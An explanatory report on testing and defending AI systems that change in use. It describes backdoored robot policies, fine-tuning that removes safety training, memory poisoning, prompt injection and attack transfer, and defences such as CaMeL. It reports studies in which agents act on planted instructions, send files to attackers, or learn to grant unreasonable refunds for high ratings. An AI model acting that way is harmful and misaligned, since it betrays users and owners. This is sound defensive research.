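Some weaknesses persist when a system moves from simulation to a real robot. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searched for sequences of small disturbances that would make four-legged robots fail. It found them even for state-of-the-art controllers, and confirmed the approach on a real robot. Rathbun and colleagues transferred two backdoored policies to real robots. When the trigger appeared, one robot accelerated into a collision at a junction, and another turned sharply and dropped the ball it was delivering. The robot runs were demonstrations,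 and the success rates for both tasks come from simulation. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) used printable triggers on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, and reports better results than earlier backdoor attacks.

The evidence on hostile players still comes mostly from games and simulators, so an opponent's 97% success rate in Go is not a reason to expect the same rate against a delivery robot. The failure of repairs against attackers who adapt to them is more likely to carry over, since it also happened in a different kind of experiment on a humanoid robot. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), automated agents repeatedly revised both attacks on the robot's sensors, messages and motor commands and the defenses against them. When the defenders limited how fast the robot's reported progress could change, a later attack faked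 progress just below the limit. The defended robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs with attacks that had stopped the undefended robot. The experiment covered the whole control system, so it is weaker evidence about learned policies in particular.

### Retesting a repaired policy

Retesting a policy that was patched after an attack requires an attacker trained against the patched version, with a budget that matches the threat model. Replaying the original attack is also worthwhile, since other people may copy it, but a patched version of KataGo passed that test and then lost to a retrained opponent.

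It's best to train at least two attackers against the patched system. Continuing to train the old attacker takes little compute and shows whether a variant of the same attack still works. Training another from scratch, or from an early stage of the old attacker's training, is more likely to find a different attack. Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack this way. The testers should also check the patch for side effects, such as the lost standoffs caused by the rule against passing.

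Most of the budget should go to finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them in KataGo's nine rounds of iterated training. If a new attacker succeeds within the budget, the owner can patch the policy again, but nine rounds weren't enough to protect KataGo. The owner therefore needs to decide in advance how many rounds to run before switching to the fallback.

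## Testing systems that change while in use

Wang and colleagues could play thousands of games against one fixed copy of KataGo, but many AI systems change too often to be tested that way. Suppose a bank retrains its fraud model every week and hires penetration testers to attack it once a year. The version they attack is in use for one week, or about 2% of the year. For the rest of the year, the bank relies on versions the testers have never seen. Monthly tests would raise the tested share to 23%. If the bank retrained the model nightly and still tested it once a year, the share would fall to 0.3%.

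Old test results keep some of their value after a system is retrained. Versions trained in the same way on mostly the same data probably share many weaknesses, so an attack that worked in January may well work in March. A test that found no weaknesses is a less reliable guide to later versions, because one bad batch of data can introduce a new weakness.

### What changes, and who can influence it

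An owner can't decide when to retest without knowing how the system changes. The table lists seven common ways.

| Change | Who can influence it | How a tester can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Online learning: the model adjusts its weights as people use it | Anyone who uses it | Save copies at intervals and compare their answers to fixed questions |
| Scheduled retraining on newly collected data | Customers, data suppliers and staff who label the data | Keep each data set and each version of the weights |
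| Fine-tuning: further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples | Whoever writes or chooses the examples | Run the same safety tests before and after |
| Stored memory | Users, and outsiders whose web pages, emails or files the system reads | Compare the memory before and after each session |
| New documents to search, or new tools | Authors of the documents, developers of the tools | Keep a dated list of sources and tool versions |
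| Provider updates | The provider, or someone who has broken into its systems | Check the version name and rerun a canary set |
| An agent rewriting its own instructions or code | The agent, and anyone who supplies its tasks, feedback or code | Record every edit, as programmers do for software |

Online learning, retraining and fine-tuning change a model's weights. Changes to its memory, documents and tools affect what it reads or can do, so a system can behave quite differently after testing even if its weights stay the same.

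Outsiders can influence most of these changes. If anyone can add to a system's memory by sending it an email, attackers can still do so after testing ends.

### What we know about Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a system that its users corrupted, but there is little public evidence of how it learned. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, to chat in the style of a 19-year-old American, and took it offline within 16 hours. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or supportive of Hitler.

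Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning. The Verge's report from that week, preserved in the AI Incident Database, found that users had often told Tay to "repeat after me" and it had done so. But some of its stranger remarks weren't copied this way, and a later retrospective in the same database says Tay also learned from the abuse. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's case study, classes the incident as data poisoning and reports that Tay went on to repeat offensive language to innocent users without prompting.

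Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability in its chatbot Tay, but its public explanation didn't describe how Tay learned. The unprompted remarks could have come from those 16 hours of conversation or from text Microsoft had used to train Tay before release. None of these accounts identifies a conversation that changed Tay's weights or stored data.

The two explanations call for different tests. Testers could have found the repeat command within minutes in an unchanging copy of Tay. But they would have had to hold a day of hostile conversations with Tay, then compare it with a copy saved beforehand, to find out what such conversations would teach it. Hourly copies of Tay's learned state would probably have shown which explanation was right, and the owner of any system that learns in use can keep such copies.

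### Fine-tuning and safety training

The effects of fine-tuning are much better documented. Companies often take a language model that its developer has trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tune it for their own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether such models still refuse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

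| Fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8%, 88.8% | 0.3%, 50.0% |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient" assistant | 0%, 87.3% | 0%, 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5%, 31.8% | 0.3%, 16.1% |
| Dolly, another public set | 4.5%, 23.9% | 0.6%, 12.1% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The obedience examples contained nothing toxic, and they passed every moderation tool that Qi and colleagues tried. The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter most to ordinary companies, because they show that a company can weaken a model's safety training by accident. Adding examples of refusals to the training data helped but never restored the original level of safety.

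A safety test before and after fine-tuning would have revealed all these changes, but it can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that included three trigger words and 100 refusals without them. The model then gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of plain instructions, and to 63.3% when the trigger words were added. An owner who lets someone else choose the examples therefore needs to check them as well as the finished model.

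These are 2023 models, and the exact rates won't carry over to current ones, but later research suggests the problem does. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Betley and colleagues that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. Shao and colleagues also tested models that trained on self-generated tasks, and all of them became less safe, even when this data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

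### Poisoned memories

An attacker who can't influence any training may still be able to change a system through its memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which a document causes an assistant to store a false fact about its user. For example, the assistant might store that the user always wants exported files uploaded to an address the attacker controls. The attack may have no further effect until a later conversation, when the assistant retrieves the memory and sends the attacker a file.

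Pulipaka and colleagues measured each stage separately on six models. When the models managed their own memory, the attack got them to store false preferences and beliefs in 64% to 99.8% of 500 attempts. The attack had more difficulty planting memories designed to cause harmful actions in some models, with success rates from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4.

Researchers put false memories into the memory store and gave the models new tasks. When a task was related to an action the attacker wanted, the system retrieved the memory 94% to 98% of the time, and the model then acted on it in 60% to 89% of cases. When the task was unrelated, the system retrieved the memory 13% to 18% of the time and the model acted on it in 6% to 17% of cases, so a tester who plants a memory and then asks about something else will usually see nothing wrong.

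The software around the model also affects the result. GPT-5.5 stored nearly every false memory in a setup modeled on OpenAI's, but fewer in setups modeled on Anthropic's and Google's. A test result therefore applies only to the combination of model and memory system that was tested, and an owner who replaces either needs to test again.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems using the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna. In 93 runs for each system, an agent worked through a series of office, travel, banking or messaging tasks. The attacker's text appeared once, at the end of a tool's reply during the first task. Yang and colleagues had refined this text separately for each system.

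| Memory system | Attack succeeded during the first task | Attack succeeded in at least one later task |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% of runs | 71% of runs |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% |

A tester who stopped after the first task would have rated Graphiti nearly immune. The later figures are higher partly because a series of tasks gives the attack many chances, but a real attacker also gets those chances. The attack text could also spread, because an agent that acted on it sometimes stored a record of its actions as a new memory.

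Memories from normal use can weaken the attack. Yang and colleagues also tested an agent that switched between kinds of task when its memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. With Letta, the share of later tasks affected by the attack fell from about 15% without those conversations to zero with them. With Memora, the attack affected only 5% of later tasks when the memory held those conversations, but 45% of runs still had at least one failure. Testers should therefore try both an empty memory, like a new customer's, and a well-filled one.

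An earlier attack needed only ordinary queries to the agent. Its inventors reported that they could plant a memory more than 95% of the time, and that the attack succeeded in over 70% of attempts on most data sets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that they tested it mainly in idealized conditions. The results with filled memories make that objection more plausible, though they come from a different attack.

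Testers with little time should probably start with memories that come from tools or other agents. In *MemPoison* (2026), a test of ten agents, these memories corrupted the agents' answers more often than memories that came from user input. Overall, poisoned memories pushed 55% to 67% of answers toward the attacker's goal. The same agents got more than 91% of tasks right when their memories were clean, so a test of ordinary accuracy would have given no warning. (Finding and removing a poisoned memory is part of recovery.)

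### Agents that change themselves

Systems that change themselves can also go wrong without an attacker. Shao and colleagues call this misevolution, and looked for it in agents that changed their own model, memory, tools or workflow (the way an agent divides a job into steps).

In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary programming problems and stored the strategies it learned. Its refusal rate for requests for harmful code then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of these requests for which it produced the harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so fewer than half of the lost refusals led to a harmful result. Telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material rather than rules raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

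A system's behavior can change suddenly while in use. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. It was stable at first, then became much less safe at round 60. They found in its logs that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and had come to associate refunds with good ratings. We can't estimate how common such drops in safety are from ten questions in a single simulation. But a test at round 50 would have missed this one, and the agent's model and code did not change in the next ten rounds.

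A harmful change can be hard to spot by reading it. One program improved an agent's workflow for coding problems over 20 rounds. The winning workflow, which wrote three answers and combined them, looked innocuous, but the combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, which could also be more harmful. The agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

Agents also introduced weaknesses through their tools. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could build a tool for a harmless job and then reuse it where security mattered, for example to unpack a file that might come from an attacker. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks involved unsafe behavior. Agents were even worse at rejecting malicious tools made by others. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of the copies. When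 explicitly asked to check for safety, it rejected 69%.

Under Allahbakhsh and colleagues' definition, misevolution isn't a penetration unless an attacker causes it. But an attacker could easily cause the refund problem by demanding unreasonable refunds and giving high ratings when the agent grants them. Testers of a self-changing agent should therefore spend some time trying to teach it bad habits, using only the feedback an ordinary customer could give.

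### Testing each version before release

An owner can't commission a full penetration test every week, but can check each version automatically and bring in testers for larger changes. The owner first lists everything that can change, who can influence it and how often it changes. For the security assistant, the list would include the provider's model, the assistant's instructions, its notes on past incidents, the web pages it looks up and its tools. Some changes may turn out to be unnecessary, and switching them off takes less work than testing them.

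The owner of an AI assistant can identify each version by its cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. The owner can hash the weights, instructions, memory, document collection and tools, and record the codes together. If they match the codes in the test report, the system in use is the one the testers attacked, though a match doesn't show that it is safe. The owner can't hash web pages the assistant hasn't read yet, so the assistant should save a copy of each page it uses.

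A provider can update a rented model without changing its name, so the best available way to detect an update is to check the model's behavior. If an update changes 1% of answers, a canary set of 300 randomly chosen questions has about a 95% chance of revealing it, by the same arithmetic as for 300 failed attacks. This assumes that the model normally gives the same answer each time it is asked the same question. If it doesn't, the owner has to repeat each question and compare how often each answer appears.

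New data, memories and tools then go into quarantine while the last approved version stays in service. The delay allows time to find errors. If the bank waits six weeks before training on a payment, many customers will have reported fraud by then, and the bank can correct the labels. However, the model also learns about new kinds of fraud six weeks late. Quarantining memories can be less disruptive, because the assistant can use a new note right away on the ticket it came from, and on other tickets once the note is approved.

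Before promoting a new version, the owner runs regression attacks, which are saved attacks from earlier tests and variations on them, and checks that ordinary work still succeeds. If the system has memory, each attack has to continue into later sessions with related tasks, for the reasons Pulipaka and colleagues found.

Testers should compare each new version of a system with a fixed baseline, such as the version that passed the last full test, as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, small losses can add up unnoticed. Suppose a bank accepts any new version of its fraud model that catches at most one percentage point less fraud than the last, and an attacker's false records lower the detection rate by 0.8 points a week. Every weekly version passes, but after 20 weeks the model catches 74% of fraud instead of 90%.

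Like replaying an old attack against a repaired KataGo, running regression attacks doesn't show whether a new attack would work, so the owner still needs people to look for new ones. The owner should decide in advance which changes require this search, because there will be pressure to release once a new version is ready. A reasonable set of rules might look like this.

| Change | Test required |
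|---|---|
| Routine retraining, or new memories and documents from sources already tested | Regression attacks and ordinary tasks |
| Fine-tuning on a new kind of data | The same, plus a safety test before and after and a check of the examples |
| New model, provider version or memory system | New penetration test of every objective that depends on it |
| New tool, wider permissions, or a new source that outsiders can write to | Revised threat model and a penetration test of the new route |
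| Agent's edit to its own instructions or code | Human approval, then the test required for the same edit by a developer |
| Fingerprint changes and nobody knows why | Stop using the new version and investigate a possible attack |

Small changes also add up, so the owner needs a deadline for running a full test even if no single change triggers one.

### Approving future changes in advance

Regulators have the same problem as owners, because a product may change soon after they approve it. The United States and the European Union let manufacturers get some future changes approved in advance.

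The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can then make the authorized changes without submitting a new application, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* says the plan should contain the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review, and followed a version issued in December 2024.

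Under Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a system that the Act classes as high-risk must have it assessed again after a "substantial modification". For a system that keeps learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements as it changes.

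Both rules work best for a change that the manufacturer controls. Suppose a company has approval to retrain a scan-reading model every three months on new hospital scans, provided its accuracy stays above 95%. An attacker adds mislabeled scans that all contain a small mark, and the next version learns to call any scan with that mark healthy. The company follows the approved method, measures 96% accuracy on ordinary scans and releases the new version.

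Nobody approved the backdoor, and on a natural reading Article 43(4) wouldn't exempt it, since the provider never planned it. But the company has no reason to apply for approval or seek a new assessment if it doesn't know the backdoor exists, so the legal protection begins only after somebody discovers the attack.

A plan can still make such an attack harder if it covers security as well as accuracy. The company could commit to recording where every scan came from, holding new scans in quarantine and running regression attacks on each version. The FDA's format has an obvious place for these commitments in the validation method, and an EU provider could put them in the technical documentation. (Article 15 of the AI Act separately covers resistance to attacks, including data poisoning.)

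Advance approval is harder to apply to an agent that writes memories every hour or edits its own code, because nobody can list those changes beforehand. A plan could at most set limits, such as which sources the agent may learn from and which tools it may never change. Even then, an attacker could teach it something harmful through a permitted source, as the customer in the refund example might.

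## Limiting what one successful attack can reach

Testing every new version makes a successful attack less likely but can't rule one out, so the owner also has to limit what a successful attack can do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued for taking this approach with language models in December 2025. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, warns developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect the kind of complete fix that worked for databases.

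### Why prompt injection may never be fully fixed

Developers can stop SQL injection because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model doesn't have this separation, because it predicts each token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. If a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may follow either instruction. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instructions, but these measures make the attack harder without ruling it out.

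David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. But David C considers a language model "inherently confusable", so its owner can only make attacks less likely and less harmful. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a particular use, a language model may not be suitable for it.

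Making each attack less likely to succeed is not enough if the attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks. An automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

David C advises owners to judge the possible harm by imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. Suppose an assistant can refund up to £50 at a time, and the payment system blocks it after 40 refunds a day. An attacker with complete control of the assistant can take at most £2,000 a day, or £6,000 if the owner needs three days to notice. This limit holds however badly the model behaves, if the payment system enforces both caps.

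David C also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The security assistant described earlier should therefore be unable to close a ticket while reading a stranger's web page, because the stranger couldn't close one.

### NIST's techniques applied to an AI system

Ross and colleagues list 14 techniques for building resilient systems. Five are especially useful for limiting how far an attack on a model can spread. The table applies them to the security assistant.

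| Technique | Application to the security assistant | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation: separate parts by importance and trustworthiness | The model that reads web pages runs apart from the software that changes tickets | The parts still have to exchange information, and an attacker may tamper with it |
| Privilege restriction: limit what each part may do | The assistant can raise an alert's severity but can't lower it | An attacker could raise many ratings to overwhelm the analysts |
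| Redundancy: keep several protected copies of what matters | Saved copies of the instructions and memory, and spare capacity to run the service | Identical copies of a model have identical weaknesses |
| Diversity: use different kinds of components | Fixed rules can sort alerts if the model fails | Someone has to maintain two methods |
| Non-persistence: keep things only as long as necessary | Each ticket starts with an empty context and a password that soon expires | The assistant can't learn from earlier tickets |

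Ross and colleagues warn that the techniques can conflict, so engineers have to make trade-offs. For example, if every copy of the assistant shares one memory, switching between copies is easy, but one poisoned note can affect them all. The owner could keep approved notes in a store that the assistant can read but not change, and delete everything else when a ticket closes. The assistant would lose some useful experience, but an attacker who got in through one ticket would find it much harder to reach the next.

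### CaMeL on one email task

CaMeL (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applies segmentation and privilege restriction to an AI agent by separating the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this design with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Suppose an attacker has sent the user a calendar invitation with an instruction to forward all the user's emails to an outside address.

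1. The planning model, which has not seen the calendar, receives the user's request.
2. It writes a short program for the whole task, such as:

```
schedule = read_calendar(today)
message = reading_model("Format this as a list", schedule)
send_email(to="john.doe@company.com", body=message)
```

3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the calendar, including the attacker's invitation.
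4. A second model formats the entries. It may be fooled by the planted instruction, but it has no tools and can only return text. The interpreter stores this text without showing it to the planning model.
5. The interpreter also keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may read it. It checks this record before it sends the email to John Doe.

The attacker can't make the assistant forward the user's emails, because the program has no step for that. But the attacker could still get the reading model to add a false meeting to the schedule, or a request for John Doe to approve a payment. CaMeL is not designed to prevent attacks whose only harm is misleading text.

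Narisetty and colleagues report CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No attack covered by its threat model succeeded.

Debenedetti and colleagues also found ways to leak information without breaking the program's rules. If a program takes one action when a secret value is high and another when it is low, anyone who can see the action learns something about the secret. An attacker may also be able to cause an error only for certain values and watch whether the program stops.

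### What each design pattern gives up

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, including CaMeL's, that follow the same principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger a harmful action. Each pattern does this by preventing the agent from doing certain kinds of work.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can't handle requests that the developers didn't foresee |
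| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | What it reads can't change the plan, but an attacker can still alter the contents of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a narrow answer, such as yes or no; another step combines the answers | The job has to divide into separate pieces, and a hostile document can still get itself misclassified |
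| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and returns results that the planner can pass on but not read | The planner can't react to the text, and altered text may reach someone else |
| Code, then execute | The planner writes a complete program, as in CaMeL | The program has to provide for every case in advance, and altered text remains a problem |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | The reply can't draw on details of the request, and attacks in outside data need another defense |

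The map-reduce pattern suits the security assistant fairly well. A separate model could examine each piece of evidence and answer only whether it suggests a break-in. Ordinary software could then escalate the alert after any "yes". An attacker who planted a web page could falsify the answer about that page, but evidence in a server log could still trigger escalation. The owner would have to accept more false alarms, and an attacker who could tamper with every piece of evidence would still succeed.

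Asking a person to approve each important action is an imperfect way to avoid these sacrifices. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Even a careful user may miss confidential data that an attack has hidden in an email with invisible characters. Approval is therefore most useful for a few important decisions.

### Later tests

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think that untrusted data should very rarely determine which actions an email assistant takes, so a fixed plan would make it only slightly less useful. Narisetty and colleagues are less optimistic. A user might reasonably ask an assistant to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar if the sender has requested one. The untrusted email has to influence the action in this task, and nobody has a general account of which tasks like this can be made secure.

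*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested the defenses on 60 tasks that all required the agent to change its plan along the way. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require this. In the new tasks, outside text could also contain helpful instructions, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is a separate model.

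| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting: marks outside text | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| Meta SecAlign: a model trained to resist injection | 55.0% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter: turns off tools that seem unnecessary at the start | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Progent: restricts each tool call to what the task needs | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT: plans first, then checks any departure from the plan | 30.0% | 0.8% |
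| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with any of the other three models tested, so its perfect security here has no practical value. But Li and colleagues built every task to require a change of plan, which CaMeL can't make, so the results don't show that it would fail at all real work. An owner could count how many of a hundred recent jobs needed a change of plan. If only five did, CaMeL might handle most of the rest, and people could do those five.

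The attacks followed a widely used template, so adaptive attacks could succeed far more often. Those of Nasr and colleagues nearly always beat MetaSecAlign. Li is also first author of the paper that introduced DRIFT, one of the better performers, but Li and colleagues conclude that DRIFT also loses much of its usefulness on these tasks.

Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a defense in which a language model writes the rules for tool calls and ordinary software enforces them. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack disguised the harmful action as a routine, authorized step to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because the gentler wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. Progent lowered the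 share of tasks completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%, and runs with Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that rules outside the model are harder to defeat than filters that look for suspicious text. Narisetty and colleagues tried one handwritten attack on one weak model, and their paper has not been peer-reviewed. They work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools of this kind.

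Adapting CaMeL to a new setting also takes work. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left it out of one comparison because fitting it to that benchmark would have meant replacing CaMeL's core defense. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to agents that look at a screen and click. The planner has no access to the screen, so it writes a program with branches for everything it predicts could appear there. Of the 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts.

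An attacker can steer this agent without adding a step to its program. Many plans include an instruction to close any cookie notice, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. A click can close a notice or transfer money, depending on what is under the pointer. This would make CaMeL's data rules hard to apply, so Foerster and colleagues left them out.

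### Fallbacks that remain available

Even if the owner limits the damage well, someone may have to take the model out of service, so another way of doing the work has to be ready. The four usual fallbacks fail for different reasons.

| Fallback | How it could fail | What keeps it ready |
|---|---|---|
| Older or different model | The same attack works on it, or the same provider withdraws it | Regular canary tests with the current instructions and tools, and a separate provider if possible |
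| Fixed rules | Conditions have changed, or the attacker knows the rules | A named person who updates them, and regular comparison with the model on live cases |
| Human handling | Too few staff, or staff who have forgotten how to work without the AI | Scheduled shifts without the AI, and access to the original records |
| Reduced service | Work that was supposed to wait turns out to be urgent | An agreed list of essential work, and a limit on how long the rest can wait |

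Most owners will need a combination. Suppose the security assistant sorts 2,000 alerts a day and an analyst can sort 80. Replacing it completely would take 25 analysts. If only six are available, they can handle 480 alerts a day, and the owner needs fixed rules to select which ones. The other 1,520 wait, so the backlog reaches 4,560 after three days. Before an attack, the owner can compare that backlog with the impact tolerance and either train more analysts or decide which alerts nobody needs to read.

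The fallback rules should rank alerts using the monitoring software's original data. If they use the assistant's severity ratings, an attacker who corrupts those ratings also corrupts the fallback. A replacement model also shouldn't receive the old model's memory, passwords or unfinished tickets until someone has checked them. Otherwise it may read the same planted text that compromised the old model.

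The switch to the fallback also needs protection. The model should not be able to block it, so the control belongs in separate software that a person on duty can reach. But an attacker may want to trigger the switch. If the fixed rules catch less fraud than the model, a criminal could send strange payments until the bank turned the model off, then use a method the rules don't cover. The bank could reduce this risk by holding large or unusual payments for review while it relies on the fixed rules.

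### Why a second model may not help

Owners sometimes add a second model to check the first, expecting an attack that fools one to fail against the other. The chance that an attack beats both is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{first fails}) \times P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first has failed})$$

Suppose 20% of attacks beat each of two models. If the models' weaknesses are independent, 20% of the attacks that beat the first also beat the second, so only 4% of all attacks beat both. If 80% of the attacks that beat the first also beat the second, 16% of all attacks beat both, and adding the second model stops only a fifth of the attacks that would have succeeded against the first alone.

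Transfer matters even more for a fallback, because the attacker already has an attack that worked on the first model when the second takes over. The chance that it works again is 20% if the two models' weaknesses are independent and 80% if they aren't.

In tests, how often an attack works on other models depends greatly on which model it was developed against. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested prompt injections that had succeeded on one model against others. Those that had beaten GPT-5 worked 82.5% of the time on average, while those that had beaten DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, worked 39.1% of the time. In the public competition that *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes, attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, the weakest model in the transfer test, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and worked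 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

Weaker models face a similar risk from jailbreaks. *SoK* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak methods, found that the most transferable method succeeded about 43% of the time on average against other models.

An older model is therefore a doubtful fallback after a prompt injection. If it is less robust than the newer one, an attack that beat the newer model will probably beat it too. It is a much better fallback for an outage or a legal order like the one that suspended Fable 5, when nobody has attacked the model. These experiments mostly compared models from different companies, so the owner should test its own fallback against attacks that have already beaten its main model.

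A weaker model may also add very little as a checker. Suppose 5% of attacks beat the stronger model and 40% beat the weaker one. If the 5% are all among the 40%, 5% still beat both. In the TRAP results, the attacks that beat the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that beat the weaker ones.

Attackers can also design an attack from the start to beat both models, which ordinary transfer tests don't measure. Foerster and colleagues added checks by models from two other companies to their computer-using agent, with Claude Haiku 4.5 examining the web page's code and GPT-5 examining the screenshot. The checkers had difficulty catching fake cookie notices without also flagging harmless pages. In a separate attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels led the agent's vision model to return a click position and an explanation that passed the checks. The extra checks raised token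 use from 1.88 to 6.57 times that of the unprotected agent.

A check that doesn't read the attacker's text is more likely to fail independently. For the security assistant, ordinary software could send every alert about an administrator's account to an analyst, whatever rating the model gave it. An attacker might avoid those accounts, but planting text on a web page would not change the rule.

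## Detecting an attack, stopping it and undoing its effects

A fallback limits the damage only once somebody switches to it, so the owner first has to notice the attack. The owner then has to contain it, work out what the attacker changed and undo those changes. If the system is an agent, this can mean cleaning its memory and reversing hundreds of actions.

### What to watch and what to keep

The owner of an AI system needs records so that monitoring software can detect an attack while it is happening and investigators can reconstruct it afterwards.

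| What to watch | Possible sign of an attack | What to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including retrieved documents | Text that tries to override instructions, or many small variations on one request | The full text, who sent it and when, and a copy of each document |
| Outputs | Passwords, private data or the system's own instructions in a reply | The exact reply, the model version and its settings |
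| Tool calls | A tool that the task doesn't need, or an unfamiliar recipient | The details of the call, its result, the account it used and the values it changed |
| Memory writes | A note that sets a standing rule or a payment address | The note, its source, and the older notes the model had just read |
| Quality on known cases | Worse canary results, perhaps for only one kind of case | Every answer, with the version that gave it |
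| Servers and accounts | A large outgoing transfer of a weights file | Ordinary security logs |

*AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, lists twelve log fields that cover much of this table. One is a trace number that links everything in the same session, so an investigator can follow a planted web page to the reply it influenced and the tool call that came next. The list has no separate field for memory writes, so the owner of a system with memory should add one.

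A language model may answer differently when given the same input again, so investigators can't rely on rerunning it to see what it did, as they often can with ordinary software. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore considers it essential to save the raw output. It also recommends tracking which user inputs later enter the training data. Without that record, investigators can't tell whether an attack on a conversation also reached a model that the owner retrained later.

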